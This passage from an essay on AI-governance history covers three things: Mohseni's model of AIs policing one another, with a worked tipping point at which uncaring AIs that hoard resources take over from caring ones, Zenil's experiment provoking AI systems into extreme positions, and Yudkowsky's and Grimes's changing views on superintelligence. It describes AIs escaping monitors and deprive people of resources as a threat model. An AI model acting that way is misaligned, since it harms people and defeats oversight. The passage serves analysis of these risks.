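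Mohseni also looks at AIs that police one another. An AI that cares about people leaves them some resources, so one that keeps everything grows faster unless a monitor catches and punishes it. If the monitors come from the same population of AIs, they catch fewer offenders as the uncaring ones spread. Suppose that the caring AIs leave people 20% of their resources, and that monitors begin by catching 80% of offenders and taking half of what they have. The expected penalty is then 40%, and the tipping point is

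1 − 0.20 / 0.40 = 50%.

Uncaring AIs die out if they make up less than half the population, and take over if they make up more. A balance among AIs could therefore protect people, but only while enough of those AIs care about people. This weakens Grimes's plan, but it hardly favours a single ruler, who would also have to care about people and would have no monitors. Mohseni assumes rather than proves that AIs will need people less as they become more capable. If AIs keep needing people, competition among them could keep helping people.

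Hector Zenil and colleagues are more hopeful. According to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), they argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible, so many AIs with different values should check one another, with none dominant. They gave AI systems different roles, some putting human welfare first, some the environment, and some with no particular values, and then tried to provoke them into extreme positions. Commercial models were hard to push into harmful positions but also hard to correct once they went wrong, while open-source models were easier to influence in both directions. Zenil's group sees this as support for diversity. But the experiment is weak evidence for the kind of balance Grimes had in mind, because changing a model's position in a conversation is very different from restraining an AI that has money,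 factories or weapons.

### What Grimes and Yudkowsky wanted later

Late in 2002 Yudkowsky stopped believing that he was ready to build an AI. As recently as June he had told Leitl that someone clever enough to build a seed AI would not, by default, "screw it up". In 2008 he wrote that his 1997 proposals would have killed him, and that he had constructed careful arguments for going ahead at full speed without knowing enough. He had been comparing himself with rival projects, and he now saw that he was "not being graded on a curve", since even the best project could be fatal. His new rule was not to proceed until he knew it was safe. This change of mind concerned his own competence and did not settle whether one AI should lead humanity once somebody knew how to build it.

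A commenter on the essay, apparently Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected that anyone who insisted on solving Friendliness first would probably lose the race. Another commenter replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner.

In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and should act where those wishes agreed. This is a fuller answer to the charge that programmers would impose their own values, but Grimes's complaint still applies, because living people could not overrule the AI unless their improved selves wanted them to be able to.

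Grimes still wanted to build AI, and soon. In late July 2007, writing to a mailing list about the Singularity, he called for a Manhattan Project-style effort. He thought the Singularity might arrive around 2009 and that 2012 was a ridiculously pessimistic guess. If his readers did nothing, he expected fairly mild results: androids, layoffs and a slow takeoff. He worried about who would control the technology, predicting that companies would keep the source code as a trade secret and that governments would later make it a state secret, watch any computer powerful enough to run an AI, and end independent research. He also said he wanted to profit from AI himself. He estimated that a robotics lab costing not much more than $50,000 would be enough to compete.

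A list member called Tom was unconvinced. Grimes had argued that the brain cannot be very complex because humans have so few genes, and Tom answered that a short set of instructions is no help to someone who cannot understand it. Grimes had also promised that if he somehow got ten million dollars, he would give a demonstration six months later, and Tom asked how he would spend the money. Grimes did not repeat his case for several AIs in this message. His fear of a corporate and state monopoly is compatible with that case, but the Manhattan Project was an odd model for someone who wanted power spread around, because it was a secret government programme to get a decisive weapon first.

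Yudkowsky eventually concluded that nobody should build a superintelligence. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and calls for an international halt. In June 2002 Yudkowsky had dismissed a similar proposal from Leitl as wishful thinking. He wrote then that attempts to slow AI down would slow universities before companies, companies before armies, and liberal democracies before rogue states. An international halt is meant to avoid that problem by stopping them all at the same time. It would also prevent the single ruler that Grimes feared, but it rules out his remedy, since a second superintelligence would be no protection if the first had already killed everyone.
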